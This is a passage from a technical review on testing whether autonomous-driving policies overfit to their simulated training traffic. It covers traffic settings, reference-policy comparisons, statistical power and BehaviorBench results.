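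The same file stores the lane offset without checking its size, and Traffic Manager shifts the point the car steers towards by that amount. When a long vehicle needs to swing wide at a junction, the program checks whether another car is in the way before adding the extra swing. This check doesn't cancel an offset chosen by the user, so a car with an offset of 0.8 m will keep steering towards the line even when another car is alongside.

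Density has no setting, so a tester has to control it through the number of cars and their routes. In CARLA's tutorial *Traffic manager*, the user picks random starting points and tries to place up to 50 cars on them. Some placements can fail, and 50 cars make much denser traffic in a small town than in a large one. The cars also turn at random at each junction, so density varies from street to street. The tutorial deliberately creates congestion by sending two streams of cars along routes that meet in the centre of town. A tester could do the same to make sure the ego vehicle meets the intended density.

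Traffic Manager also has its own order of priority at junctions, which does not follow traffic law. In the guide's example, cars on a roundabout yield to one trying to enter. This can cause crashes that have little to do with the four settings, so a tester may want to analyse junctions separately.

### Values in published studies

Published studies differ widely in their settings, partly because they have different purposes.

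Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, wanted driving styles that a neural network could learn to tell apart, so they gave their simulated drivers headways of either 0.25 or 1.75 s. At 15 m/s, the aggressive drivers aim for a gap of 4.75 m, which is shorter than a 5 m car. The ego vehicle could not merge between two of them unless one made room, so this setting would be unsuitable for a slightly harder test.

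Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Synth It Like KITTI*, used CARLA to create training data for a network that detects cars in laser scans. They found that Traffic Manager's cars moved quite uniformly by default, so they varied the settings and let cars change lanes at random or make illegal U-turns. The background vehicles sometimes crashed into one another and caused jams. Marcus and colleagues accepted this because unusual scenes can make a detector more robust. The same crashes would make it harder to establish fault in a test of a driving policy.

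| Study | Headway or following distance | Target speed | Density | Lateral offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton and Kochenderfer | 0.25 or 1.75 s | 10, 15 or 30 m/s on average | about 13 cars per km of lane at the start | not varied |
| Marcus and colleagues | 0.2 to 3 m | up to 30 km/h over the limit | random number of cars | up to 0.2 m either way |
| Yan and colleagues, ring road | not varied | not varied | 81 to 96 cars per km | not varied |
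| Mu and colleagues, training | 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 s | one value for each driver profile | not compared here | not compared here |
| Mavrogiannis and colleagues | 1.2 or 1.5 s | not compared here | 5 to 40 cars in total | not compared here |

The headway change from 1.5 to 1.2 s in *B-GAP* is the closest of these to a small shift, though other driving habits changed too. For comparison with people, Treiber and colleagues give a typical headway of 1.6 s and the German authorities give 1.8 s, but these are values chosen by modellers and a regulator, not a distribution of measured headways. A test at 1.2 s is more assertive than either, but much milder than one at 0.25 s.

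Marcus and colleagues' lateral offset of up to 0.2 m suits most lanes, but their speed range would be harder to justify in a robustness test. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the fastest cars would exceed the limit by 30 km/h, or 60%, and would need more than two and a half times the braking distance of a car travelling at the limit.

### One aggressiveness parameter or separate settings

A single aggressiveness parameter that makes the traffic harder as it rises would be simpler, but blending the settings of a cautious and an aggressive driver, which is one way to build it, leaves out some of Morton and Kochenderfer's four kinds of driver.

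| Driver | Target speed | Standing gap | Headway | Maximum acceleration and comfortable braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 1 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 30 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 5 m/s² |
| Tailgater | 15 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 1 m/s² |
| Speeder | 30 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 5 m/s² |

A blend of the passive and aggressive drivers never produces a tailgater, who follows closely at low speed, or a speeder, who drives fast but keeps a long gap. A policy might handle speeders well and tailgaters badly. If the test varied only a single scale of aggressiveness, the policy's failures would appear at some intermediate level, and the developer would not know which habit caused them.

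A small step along the scale can also change some settings by a much larger percentage than others. Moving a tenth of the way from passive to aggressive raises the target speed by 20%, from 10 to 12 m/s, and the maximum acceleration by 40%, but shortens the headway by only 9%, from 1.75 to 1.6 s.

Morton and Kochenderfer offer some evidence in favour of a single number too. They trained a network to summarize each driver's behaviour without specifying that there were four kinds of driver. A two-dimensional summary, used for plotting, largely separated all four, but the policy that used the summary performed about as well when it had only one dimension. One number can therefore be enough to identify a driver's style. But the number is only a label, so a higher one need not mean that the driver is harder to share a road with.

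Another approach keeps a few whole driving styles and changes how common each one is. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *HAD-Gen*, sort recorded drivers into cautious, normal and aggressive by measuring two quantities at each moment:

time headway = gap / own speed

inverse time to collision = closing speed / gap

At 15 m/s, a car 20 m behind another has a time headway of 1.33 s whether or not it is catching up. If it is closing at 5 m/s, its inverse time to collision is 0.25 per second, and at that rate it would crash in 4 s. Using both quantities distinguishes a driver who usually follows closely from one who is about to hit something. Wang and colleagues call a driver aggressive if a large share of the drive falls into the high-risk range.

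One approach is to train a separate policy for each driving style and use more aggressive drivers to make a scenario more dangerous. Because the styles come from recordings, each one combines habits that occur together in real drivers, which hand-picked settings may not. But the tester cannot change headway without also changing the driver's other habits.

A game-theoretic aggressiveness parameter instead controls how a driver resolves a conflict. In a simple version, the driver predicts how the other car would respond to each action, then picks the action with the lowest total penalty for both drivers. The higher the parameter, the less the other driver's penalty counts.

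Suppose the ego vehicle wants to merge in front of a background vehicle. If the background vehicle opens a gap, it loses 2 s and the ego vehicle loses nothing. If it holds its speed, it loses nothing, but the ego vehicle has to wait 5 s. With a weight w on the ego vehicle's delay, the background vehicle opens the gap if

2 < 5w,

or in other words if w is above 0.4. A lower weight means a more aggressive driver. The politeness factor in the lane-change rule MOBIL is based on the same idea, but it weighs changes in acceleration instead of delays.

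This parameter can stop a background vehicle from yielding, which none of the four main settings does for IDM cars. It is therefore well suited to finding a policy that merges regardless of whether the other car yields, because the other car always gave way in training. But the change is abrupt, since the driver in this example behaves the same from 0.5 down to 0.41 and never yields at 0.39.

Giving each driver a random weight makes the change more gradual. If the training weights are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, a quarter of the drivers refuse to yield in this merge. Shifting the range to 0.25–0.65 raises that share to 37.5%. Drivers both yielded and refused in training, so the test only makes refusals more common. If all the training drivers had yielded, even a few refusals would be a new kind of situation, and the tester should report them as such.

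Separate settings are better for finding suitable traffic because the tester can see which change makes a difference. Once the tester has chosen the values, a single name such as "level 2" is convenient for reporting, as long as the report also lists the settings it stands for.

### A procedure for finding suitable traffic

A tester can find suitable values by starting from the training traffic and making it harder in small steps. The following procedure is a suggestion based on the two limits. It assumes the tester has a reference policy and a careful-driver model to check crashes.

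1. Reproduce the training traffic. Record its actual headways, speeds, density and offsets, and run the reference policy in it.
2. Change one setting by a small amount, such as 0.1 s of headway or 5% of target speed.
3. Run the new traffic without the ego vehicle and check that it flows and does not crash by itself.
4. Run the reference policy in the new traffic, with the same starting positions and random seeds as before.
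5. Continue in small steps until unavoidable crashes become too common, then go back to the last acceptable value.
6. Repeat this for the other settings, then combine smaller changes and check the combination in the same way.

The run without the ego vehicle matters because traffic that crashes by itself will also crash during the test and may involve the ego vehicle in collisions it didn't cause. This check is most important for learned traffic. In Wang and colleagues' generalization test, the simulated drivers had a collision rate of 6.91%. If the upper limit for unavoidable crashes is 1%, traffic with a rate that high could reach the limit before the new settings added any crashes.

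If no crash occurs in 300 runs, the tester can be about 95% confident that the crash rate is below 1% of runs. This is reassuring only if the simulator allows crashes. Yan and colleagues use safety checks in the traffic simulator SUMO that prevent most collisions, so unsafe settings could go unnoticed. When such checks are on, the tester should also count emergency braking and traffic that comes to a standstill.

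CARLA can cause a similar problem. To save computing time, its optional hybrid mode simulates full physics only within a set distance of the ego vehicle (50 m by default) and moves all other cars in small jumps. Without an ego vehicle, it switches off full physics for every car. According to the source code, cars moved in jumps also ignore the lane offset. The check would then cover traffic quite different from that in the test, so the tester should turn hybrid mode off.

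Reusing the same random seed makes the comparison fairer because it repeats the starting conditions. In CARLA, this works only in synchronous mode, where the simulator and Traffic Manager advance together. The tester must also set the seed again each time the map reloads. Two runs with the same seed will still differ once the new settings or the ego vehicle change how other cars move.

The made-up results below show how a tester might use the procedure. Each row represents 1,000 runs of the reference policy. The upper limit for unavoidable crashes is 1%.

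| Traffic | Reference policy fails | Unavoidable crashes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: headway 1.5 s, 34 cars per km | 4.0% | 0.1% | starting point |
| Headway 1.4 s | 4.4% | 0.1% | too close to training to tell apart |
| Headway 1.2 s | 7.0% | 0.3% | suitable |
| Headway 1.0 s | 13% | 1.8% | too aggressive |
| Headway 1.2 s, 40 cars per km, speed +10%, offsets up to 0.2 m | 15% | 2.1% | too aggressive |
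| Headway 1.3 s, 37 cars per km, speed +5%, offsets up to 0.1 m | 7.5% | 0.4% | suitable |

Only headway differs from training in the second, third and fourth rows. The tester stops at 1.2 s because the next step goes over the limit. With 1,000 runs, the tester needs four or fewer unavoidable crashes to be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because an observed rate just under 1% could easily occur by chance even if the true rate were above 1%.

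The changes in the fifth row are too large in combination, so the tester roughly halves each of them in the last row. The tester pairs a headway of 1.3 s with a density of 37 cars per kilometre because, by the earlier formula, about that many cars fit at 15 m/s (1000/26.5 = 37.7), so the traffic can become denser without slowing down.

The test should keep the versions that change only one setting as well as the combination. If a policy does badly in the combined traffic, running it with only the shorter headway or only the higher speed shows which change it has trouble with. The tester should finalize all the versions before running the policy.

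## How to tell overfitting from added difficulty

A policy will usually crash more often in the test traffic than it did in its training traffic. It may have overfitted, or the test traffic may be harder for any driver, and the policy's own crash rate isn't enough to tell which. The tester also needs to measure how much more often the reference policy crashes in the test traffic than in the training traffic. This increase estimates the effect of the added difficulty on a driver that hasn't learned the tested policy's habits.

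### Subtracting the reference policy's rise

Let c(π, X) be the share of runs in which policy π has an at-fault collision in traffic X. The rise that difficulty leaves unexplained is

E = [c(π, test) − c(π, training)] − [c(ref, test) − c(ref, training)].

Suppose the policy's at-fault collisions rise from 2% of runs to 8%, and the reference policy's from 3% to 5%. The rises are 6 and 2 percentage points, so E is 4 points, which is evidence of overfitting. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences.

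The calculation assumes that, without overfitting, both crash rates would have risen by the same number of points. This is most plausible when the two policies start from similar rates. If a policy went from 6% to 10% while the reference policy went from 3% to 5%, E would be 2 points, even though both rates grew by a factor of 5/3. If harder traffic multiplies crash rates instead of adding to them, it accounts for both increases. The conclusion in the first example holds either way, since 2% × 5/3 is 3.3%, which is still 4.7 points below the observed rate. A tester should do both calculations and distrust a finding that holds under only one.

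When traffic is so hard that every policy nearly always fails, the drops in their success rates can't show which one overfitted more. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tested four policies in traffic that included cars trained to make the ego vehicle fail. At a merge, the policies' success rates fell from 65–85% to 8–10%. The best policy lost 76 points and the weakest 55, but this was mainly because the best started higher, so the 21-point gap is no evidence that it had overfitted more.

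At-fault collisions suit this calculation better than an overall benchmark score, which can fall for unrelated reasons. Some scoring rules reward a policy for staying close to what the recorded human driver did. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that the recording becomes harder to follow as background vehicles react more, so a policy loses points under these rules however well it drives.

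### How each kind of reference policy can mislead

A rule-based planner is an attractive reference because it has no training traffic to overfit to. But its designers built in assumptions that the traffic model may share. In IDM traffic, for example, the cars around PDM-Closed follow the same formula that PDM-Closed uses to generate its candidate paths.

The error can go in either direction. Suppose the test traffic would raise an unbiased driver's crash rate by 2 points and, as before, raises the tested policy's by 6.

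| Test traffic | Rule-based planner's rise | E | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM cars with shorter headways | 0.5 points, because IDM cars still suit it | 5.5 points | overfitting looks worse than it is |
| Learned traffic | 4 points, because it also loses its advantage | 2 points | overfitting looks milder than it is |

Some evidence supports the second row. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones, and the rule-based planners' scores fell. The paper suggests that these planners had benefited from the simple way IDM cars react.

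A rule-based planner may also avoid the manoeuvre that has become harder. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, so its crash rate hardly depends on the size of the gaps in the next lane. If the policy under test changes lanes often, the small rise in the planner's crash rate is a poor estimate of how much harder lane changes have become. The tester can check this by counting how often each one changes lanes.

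A learned policy trained on varied traffic is a closer comparison if it has the same network, rewards and amount of practice as the policy under test, because the two then differ mainly in the variety of their training traffic. However, if the reference policy has trained in the test settings, its results will understate the added difficulty. The tester can prevent this by ending the reference policy's training range short of the test values.

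Varied settings don't guarantee varied behaviour. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) describes how nuPlan's IDM cars ignore a car trying to enter their lane, then brake too hard if it merges anyway. A policy trained with a hundred IDM headways could learn to exploit this braking as easily as one trained with a single headway. In traffic where drivers don't yield, both policies would crash more and E would be close to zero. A low E therefore rules out only overfitting that the reference policy doesn't share.

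The tester could instead use a policy trained on the test traffic. Its score shows how well a policy can do after training in that traffic, but not how much a capable policy new to it would lose. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve changing traffic settings. It uses 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one adds something that standard CARLA lacks, such as an animal crossing or a road blocked by hay bales. On the changed routes, seven learned policies lost an average of 16.3% of their combined score, while a rule-based planner lost 1.7%.

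The changes may have added more difficulty than the planner's small loss suggests, because the researchers had extended the planner to solve these scenarios. The planner also gets the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it detects unfamiliar-looking obstacles as easily as familiar ones, while a policy that drives from camera images may not. The planner's success proves that a scenario can be solved, but a reference policy for measuring overfitting should have the same inputs as the policy under test and no special preparation.

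One reference policy is not enough to tell overfitting from added difficulty, because a test can be hard for one system and easy for another. Consistent with this, Weng and colleagues prove that, averaged over every conceivable system, all ways of prioritizing the same set of situations find failures equally quickly. Reference policies are still useful, because real driving policies are much more alike than conceivable systems in general. If E is 4 points with one reference policy and 3 with a different kind, the evidence for overfitting is fairly good. If E is 4 with one and −1 with the other, the result mostly reflects the choice of reference.

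### Running every policy in every kind of traffic

A tester with several policies and several traffic models can run every combination and arrange the results in a grid. Distelzweig and colleagues did this with five planners and eight kinds of traffic. The made-up grid below shows at-fault collisions as a percentage of runs.

| Policy | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | Imitation traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
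| Trained with IDM cars | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Trained in self-play | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Trained with imitation-learned cars | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If one kind of traffic were simply harder, every policy would crash more in it. Here, IDM and self-play traffic have the same average crash rate of 4%, but each policy does best in the traffic it trained in. To measure this home advantage, the tester can compare each result with the rate that would be expected if only the general quality of the policy and the general difficulty of the traffic mattered:

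expected rate = policy's average + traffic's average − overall average.

For the IDM-trained policy in IDM traffic, this is 5.7 + 4.0 − 4.6 = 5.1%. The actual rate is 2%, so its home advantage is about 3.1 points. The imitation-trained policy's home advantage is only 1.8 points.

The grid also shows how training the reference policy on the test traffic distorts E. When the traffic changes from IDM to self-play, the IDM-trained policy's crash rate rises by 5 points, while the self-play policy's rate falls by 5 points because it trained in that traffic. With the self-play policy as the reference, E is therefore 10 points, half of which comes from the reference policy's own overfitting. With the imitation-trained policy as the reference, E is 5 points. Zhang, Xue and colleagues handle the problem by treating each policy's result in its own training traffic as an upper bound and leaving it out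 of their rankings.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses a related check called cross-play. The researchers mixed self-play policies from training runs that differed only in their random seeds. This traffic should be about as hard as self-play traffic, since the same method produced all the drivers. A rise in crashes would suggest that each policy had developed conventions that only its own copies follow, such as who goes first at a narrow gap. Cross-play can't reveal a habit that every training run produces.

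### Failures tied to one setting

The columns of a grid can also be versions of one traffic model with different settings. If E is 4 points with a headway of 1.2 s but close to zero with faster cars or larger lateral offsets, the policy has probably come to rely on the length of the gaps. The tester can check recordings of the crashes to see whether most happen during merges, and can also run tests at 1.4 and 1.3 s. If the policy's crash rate jumps at 1.4 s while the reference policy's barely changes, that suggests the policy's driving is tuned to the 1.5 s gaps it was trained on. If the crashes appear only in learned traffic, regardless of headway, the policy more likely depends on how other drivers respond to it.

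Making the traffic easier can provide stronger evidence of overfitting. Suppose that when the headway increases to 1.8 s, the reference policy's crash rate drops from 3% to 2% but the tested policy's rises from 2% to 4%. Added difficulty is then unlikely to explain the rise, which suggests overfitting. A good score in easier traffic, however, is little evidence that a policy hasn't overfit.

Another option is to change something that should not affect the driving. In one type of *Fail2Drive* scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary car, the ego vehicle still had to give way, but two of the learned policies collided noticeably more often. The researchers conclude that both policies seem to assume that only emergency vehicles break right-of-way rules.

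### How many runs the comparison needs

At-fault collisions are rare, so small samples say little about them. If n runs in each condition give crash rates p and q, the standard error of the rise is

√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n].

The standard error of a rise from 2% to 5% is 1.2 percentage points with 500 runs per condition and 3.7 points with 50. E has a larger standard error than a single rise because it combines four uncertain rates. The table covers the 2%-to-5% rise and the earlier example in which E is 4 points. The usual minimum for taking a difference seriously is about two standard errors.

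| Runs per condition | Rise from 2% to 5% | E of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 standard errors | 0.7 standard errors |
| 500 | 2.6 standard errors | 2.2 standard errors |
| 2,000 | 5.2 standard errors | 4.3 standard errors |

With 50 runs, the rise from 2% to 5% is one or two extra crashes. With 500, E is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 7.6 points. Detecting an E of 2 points at similar crash rates would take roughly 1,700 runs per condition.

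Using the same starting positions and random seeds in every condition can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a policy crashes from 10 of 500 starting positions in training traffic and from 25 of the same 500 in test traffic. If 8 positions lead to a crash in both, then 2 lead to a crash only in training traffic and 17 only in test traffic. The increase is then 3.5 standard errors, compared with 2.6 without pairing. If no position led to a crash in both, pairing would not help. The benefit may be small in practice because runs with the same seed soon diverge, and in CARLA this sometimes happens even with identical settings.

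Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) paired their runs in this way when they studied automated cars that try to reduce congestion at a motorway merge. They ran every policy on the same 100 random seeds. They also ran those seeds without automated cars, which gave them a baseline for how much busier traffic slows everyone down.

Repeated runs from one starting position give less information than runs from new ones. Zhang, Xue and colleagues created 200 starting cases for each road layout and ran each case ten times, so each result in their grid comes from 2,000 runs. If the outcomes of runs from the same case had a correlation of 0.3, those 2,000 runs would measure a crash rate about as precisely as 2,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 540 independent runs.

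### Several training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies that behave quite differently, so more test runs of one policy can't show whether its training was lucky or unlucky. Gerstenecker and colleagues averaged over three evaluation seeds, but most of the policies they tested were single trained copies that other researchers had released. Hagedorn and colleagues deliberately chose released copies to keep variation between training runs out of their comparison. The conclusions therefore apply to those copies and may not hold for the methods that produced them.

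Finding out whether a training method causes overfitting requires repeating the training. Suppose three training runs give values of E of 1, 4 and 7 points. The mean is 4, but its 95% confidence interval is about −3.5 to 11.5, so the method may cause no overfitting. With values of 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the interval is about 2.8 to 5.2. A developer who plans to use one particular policy needs only that policy's result.

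### Fixing the settings before seeing results

A tester who tries many settings and reports only the most striking result may find overfitting where there is none. If a policy has not overfitted and the tester tries 20 independent settings, there is about a 40% chance that at least one produces an E more than two standard errors above zero. The tester should therefore write down the settings, the reference policies, the fault rule and the number of runs before the policy under test drives.

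The reference policy needs a fresh set of runs for calculating E, separate from the runs used to choose the settings. The chosen setting may have counted as harder than training partly because the reference policy had an unlucky set of runs. Reusing those runs would then overstate the reference policy's rise and hide some of the tested policy's overfitting.

Choosing among policies by their test results causes a similar error. Zhang, Macke and colleagues trained 30 policies under different conditions and picked the one that did best on their test conditions. A winner chosen this way usually looks better than it is. If 30 policies each had a true crash rate of 5% and drove 100 independent runs, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the best of them crashed at most once. The researchers then tested their winner on roads with two merges or two lanes. This was a fairer measure because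 those roads had played no part in the choice.

### Policies that avoid crashes by stopping

A policy can keep E low by hardly driving. Under nuPlan's contact rules, a stationary ego vehicle is never at fault in a crash, so a policy that stops whenever the traffic looks unfamiliar will have few at-fault collisions. It may still have collisions that are not counted as its fault. *CaRL* (2025) notes that standing still can lead to collisions with replayed cars.

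An overfitted policy may get stuck more often rather than crash more often, so its collision rate can make it look robust. Suppose a policy's at-fault collision rate stays at 2% in the test traffic while the reference policy's rises from 3% to 5%, which makes E −2 points. Suppose also that the share of runs in which the policy gets stuck, neither crashing nor arriving, rises from 5% to 30%, while the reference policy's rises from 6% to 10%. Subtracting the reference policy's increase from the policy's leaves 21 points unexplained, so the policy may well have overfitted.

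For this reason, Zhang, Xue and colleagues report safety and success separately. A run is safe if the ego vehicle avoids collisions and stays on its road, lane and route, and successful only if the vehicle also gets through the junction or merge in time.

Less obvious changes, such as slower driving, also matter. In *Fail2Drive* scenes with harmless objects near the lane, two policies kept high scores but drove about 10% slower on average, which Gerstenecker and colleagues interpret as a sign of uncertainty. Slowing down may be sensible in harder traffic, so the tester should compare the slowdown with the reference policy's. Counting at-fault collisions per merge, rather than in total, also helps. A policy with 10 in 500 merges during training and 10 in 200 merges during the test has gone from a 2% collision rate to 5%.

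### When the test becomes a training target

Publishing such a test could make it useless, because developers can add its short headways to their training traffic or keep whichever version of a policy scores best. Later results would then measure how well developers had prepared for the test. Researchers do adopt published tests quickly. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving policies that use language, used *Fail2Drive* within about two months of its publication.

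The simplest safeguard against overfitting is to ban training on the test material. *Fail2Drive* forbids developers from training on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects, but allows general pretraining on other data. The rule can't prevent a developer from testing 30 versions of a policy and submitting the best.

Even when the test scenes are kept out of training, a policy may have trained with drivers similar to those in the test. *CounterPlay* (2026), which gives self-play policies further training, uses 80,000 recorded scenes for training and reserves BehaviorBench's test scenes for evaluation. But its starting policy follows BehaviorBench's recipe for training drivers with adjustable rewards, and four of the eight kinds of test traffic use drivers of that type. Some of the driving styles in the test are therefore probably familiar to the policy. *CounterPlay* reports separate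 scores for each kind of traffic, so readers can at least compare results on the styles that are probably familiar with results on the rest.

The tester can also publish the procedure and the range of settings, but draw the exact values only after developers have submitted their policies. A developer who knows that the mean headway will be between 1.1 and 1.4 s can still prepare, but the policy has to work across the whole range.

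Such preparation is arguably also welcome, because a policy that learns to handle short headways in training has become a better driver. Its training traffic now includes those headways, so the next test has to go slightly beyond them. Developers therefore have to disclose their training traffic, and policies with different training no longer take the same test, so they can't be ranked by their values of E. Once the training traffic is so hard that any further step would exceed the limit on unavoidable crashes, the tester has to change how the other drivers respond, for example by switching to a different traffic model.

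## What experiments have found about overfitting to training traffic

The most direct evidence of overfitting comes from BehaviorBench, a benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026. It runs each policy through the same scenes with eight kinds of background traffic. A policy that relies on how one kind behaves should do worse among the others. Most of these kinds differ greatly, so the benchmark tests large changes in traffic rather than slight ones.

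### BehaviorBench's scenes, score and traffic

Each scene starts from a Waymo recording. Random1k is a random sample of 1,000 scenes, and Interactive1k contains the 1,000 scenes with the highest interactivity scores. A scene scores highly if many recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's path, if the ego vehicle spends a long time within 3 s of a collision, or if it brakes and steers a lot near other cars. The number of cars nearby and the distance to the goal also affect the score. The researchers halved the total if the ego vehicle could reach its goal without changing lanes or turning.

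The benchmark scores a policy's driving in each scene as

score = N × R × G × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring).

N is 1 if the ego vehicle has no at-fault collision, R is 1 if it stays on the road, and G is 1 if it reaches its goal. Each is otherwise 0, and a single 0 makes the scene's score zero. Alignment is the share of time the vehicle points within 15° of its lane's direction, and centring measures how close it stays to the centre line. The final score is the average of the scene scores, multiplied by 100.

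Four of the eight kinds of traffic are IDM cars, a self-play policy, the imitation model SMART and replayed recordings. Three more come from a single network, trained with varied rewards, that the researchers set to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The last kind mixes these three styles. An aggressive driver gets its reward for reaching the goal at any speed up to 30 m/s and receives a small penalty for a collision. A cautious driver gets the reward only if it arrives at under 5 m/s, and its collision penalty is 15 times as large.

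### The self-play policy among unfamiliar drivers

The self-play policy tested on the interactive set was trained with a simple reward for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Background traffic | Score | Reached its goal | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 59.5 | 97% | 0.5% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 96% | 0.9% |
| Normal | 54.1 | 89% | 3.4% |
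| Mixed styles | 51.5 | 87% | 3.1% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 82% | 4.6% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 76% | 5.9% |
| Replayed recordings | 38.8 | 64% | 21.2% |

The policy scores only 59.5 even among copies of itself, because it drives roughly. It reaches nearly every goal, but its comfort score is 25 out of 100.

The policy does best in the traffic it trained in, and its score falls 22%, from 59.5 to 46.7, in IDM traffic. This drop is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because the same change of traffic lowered the scores of PDM-Closed and SMART by 17% each and the score of a planner that follows the IDM by 27%. IDM traffic seems to make goals harder to reach for all of them.

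The collision rates are more informative. The next table shows the change in each planner's at-fault collision rate, in percentage points, when other traffic replaces the self-play traffic.

| New traffic | Self-play policy | PDM-Closed | IDM planner | SMART planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| SMART | +4.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| IDM | +3.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +10.8 |
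| Cautious | +5.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +11.8 |
| Replayed recordings | +20.7 | +2.2 | +2.1 | +5.2 |

In SMART traffic, the self-play policy's collision rate rises by about 4 points, while the other planners' rates barely change. With PDM-Closed as the reference policy, the difference between the rises is 4 points, or almost five standard errors. SMART has an advantage in this traffic because the surrounding vehicles are also driven by SMART, but the two rule-based planners have no such advantage, and their collision rates also barely change. This is good evidence that the self-play policy overfitted.

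In IDM traffic, the self-play policy has about 3 percentage points of unexplained collisions when compared with the rule-based planners, but none when compared with SMART, because SMART's own collision rate rises from 3.5% to 14.3%. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART is poorly calibrated to drivers who yield. The rule-based planners are also imperfect references, because they probably get into far fewer conflicts than a policy that reaches its goal in 97% of scenes. In self-play traffic, PDM-Closed reaches its goal in 31% of scenes and the IDM planner in 21%.

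The self-play policy's crash rate rises most by far in replayed traffic, where the rates of all three reference policies rise much less. The self-play policy trained only among cars that could react to it, and it seems to have learned to rely on their reactions. Human drivers also rely on others to react, so some of these crashes would not happen on a real road. Still, a crash rate of 21% suggests that the policy leaves little margin for a driver who fails to react.

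The same pattern appears in the random scenes, with lower collision rates. The self-play policy's at-fault collision rate is 0.3% among copies of itself, 1.4% among IDM cars, 1.7% in SMART traffic and 9.5% in replayed traffic. Overfitting therefore does less harm where there is less interaction, which is one reason the problem can go unnoticed in an undemanding test.

### More training with the same drivers

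Distelzweig and colleagues tested saved versions of the policy throughout training, up to 10¹¹ steps, to check whether it had trained for long enough. A step is one car driving for a tenth of a second, so the full training amounts to about 317 years of driving. The full training took roughly 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

The collision rate among copies of the policy was close to zero at every point tested. Among IDM cars, it stayed about ten times higher and did not steadily fall. More training does not prepare a policy for unfamiliar drivers if the drivers it trains with never do what the unfamiliar ones do.

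A second policy, trained with a more detailed reward that covered comfort, lane position and speed, showed an even larger gap between the two kinds of traffic. A more detailed reward describes good driving better, but it does not help a policy predict how other drivers will behave.

### Varied rewards in self-play

In Gigaflow, a large self-play project, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car its own random reward weights. They claim that this variety makes a self-play policy robust. Distelzweig and colleagues accept the claim and call the approach highly effective. Their results do not contradict it, because the policy that overfitted had fixed rewards.

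They see two practical drawbacks. The first is the amount of training. Gigaflow's policy trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km, while the cars in their own training covered about 100 million km, assuming an average speed of 10 m/s. The second is that the developer still has to choose how widely the reward weights vary.

The two projects differ in both the variety and the amount of training, so comparing them cannot show which made the difference. The flat collision rate in IDM traffic suggests that more training alone would not have been enough. A cleaner test would train two policies for the same number of steps, one with fixed rewards and one with varied rewards, and run both in unfamiliar traffic.

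Distelzweig and colleagues trained their network with varied rewards for the same 10¹¹ steps, which gave them most of what this test needs. But they used the network mainly to drive the background vehicles and did not include it among the five planners in their main comparison. They did have it drive the ego vehicle among IDM cars to check its three driving styles. The aggressive style crashed most often, and the cautious style crashed slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers think hesitating in dense traffic can itself provoke dangerous situations.

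### Policies that held up among aggressive or unresponsive drivers

In tests from 2026, the self-play policy lost only about one point of its score in BehaviorBench's aggressive traffic, and its at-fault collision rate stayed below 1%. Taken alone, these results make the policy seem robust to difficult drivers.

The reward weights suggest another explanation, which is that the aggressive drivers are the most similar of the three styles to the cars the self-play policy trained with. The collision penalty had a weight of 0.5 in the self-play policy's training, compared with 0.2 for the aggressive drivers and 3.0 for the normal and cautious drivers. Neither the self-play policy nor the aggressive drivers had any reward for comfort, and both could arrive at their goals at high speed. The aggressive traffic was also easier than self-play traffic, since the other three planners had fewer at-fault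 collisions in it. Traffic labeled "aggressive" is therefore not necessarily unfamiliar or difficult for a given policy.

Replayed cars are the extreme case of unresponsive drivers. PDM-Closed had at-fault collisions with them in 3.1% of the interactive scenes, but it reached its goal in only 21%. SMART reached its goal in 46%, slightly more than when SMART also drove the other cars, but its at-fault collision rate rose from 4.3% to 8.7%. SMART learned by imitating recorded drivers, so replayed traffic is not very different from what it trained on.

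Distelzweig and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from overfitting by adding rules. Their hybrid planner normally follows PDM-Closed. If all of PDM-Closed's candidate paths would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the planner switches to the self-play policy. It simulates each of that policy's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the one with the best score.

| Traffic | At-fault collisions, self-play policy | At-fault collisions, hybrid planner |
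|---|---|---|
| IDM | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 14.6% |

The hybrid planner reduced collisions most among IDM and cautious cars, and had less effect in SMART and replayed traffic. It reached fewer goals than the self-play policy in all four kinds of traffic (67% instead of 80% in IDM traffic, for example), so some of the reduction in collisions may come from driving less far. The planner's rules also use the IDM, the same model that drives the cars in IDM traffic, which could explain part of the improvement there.

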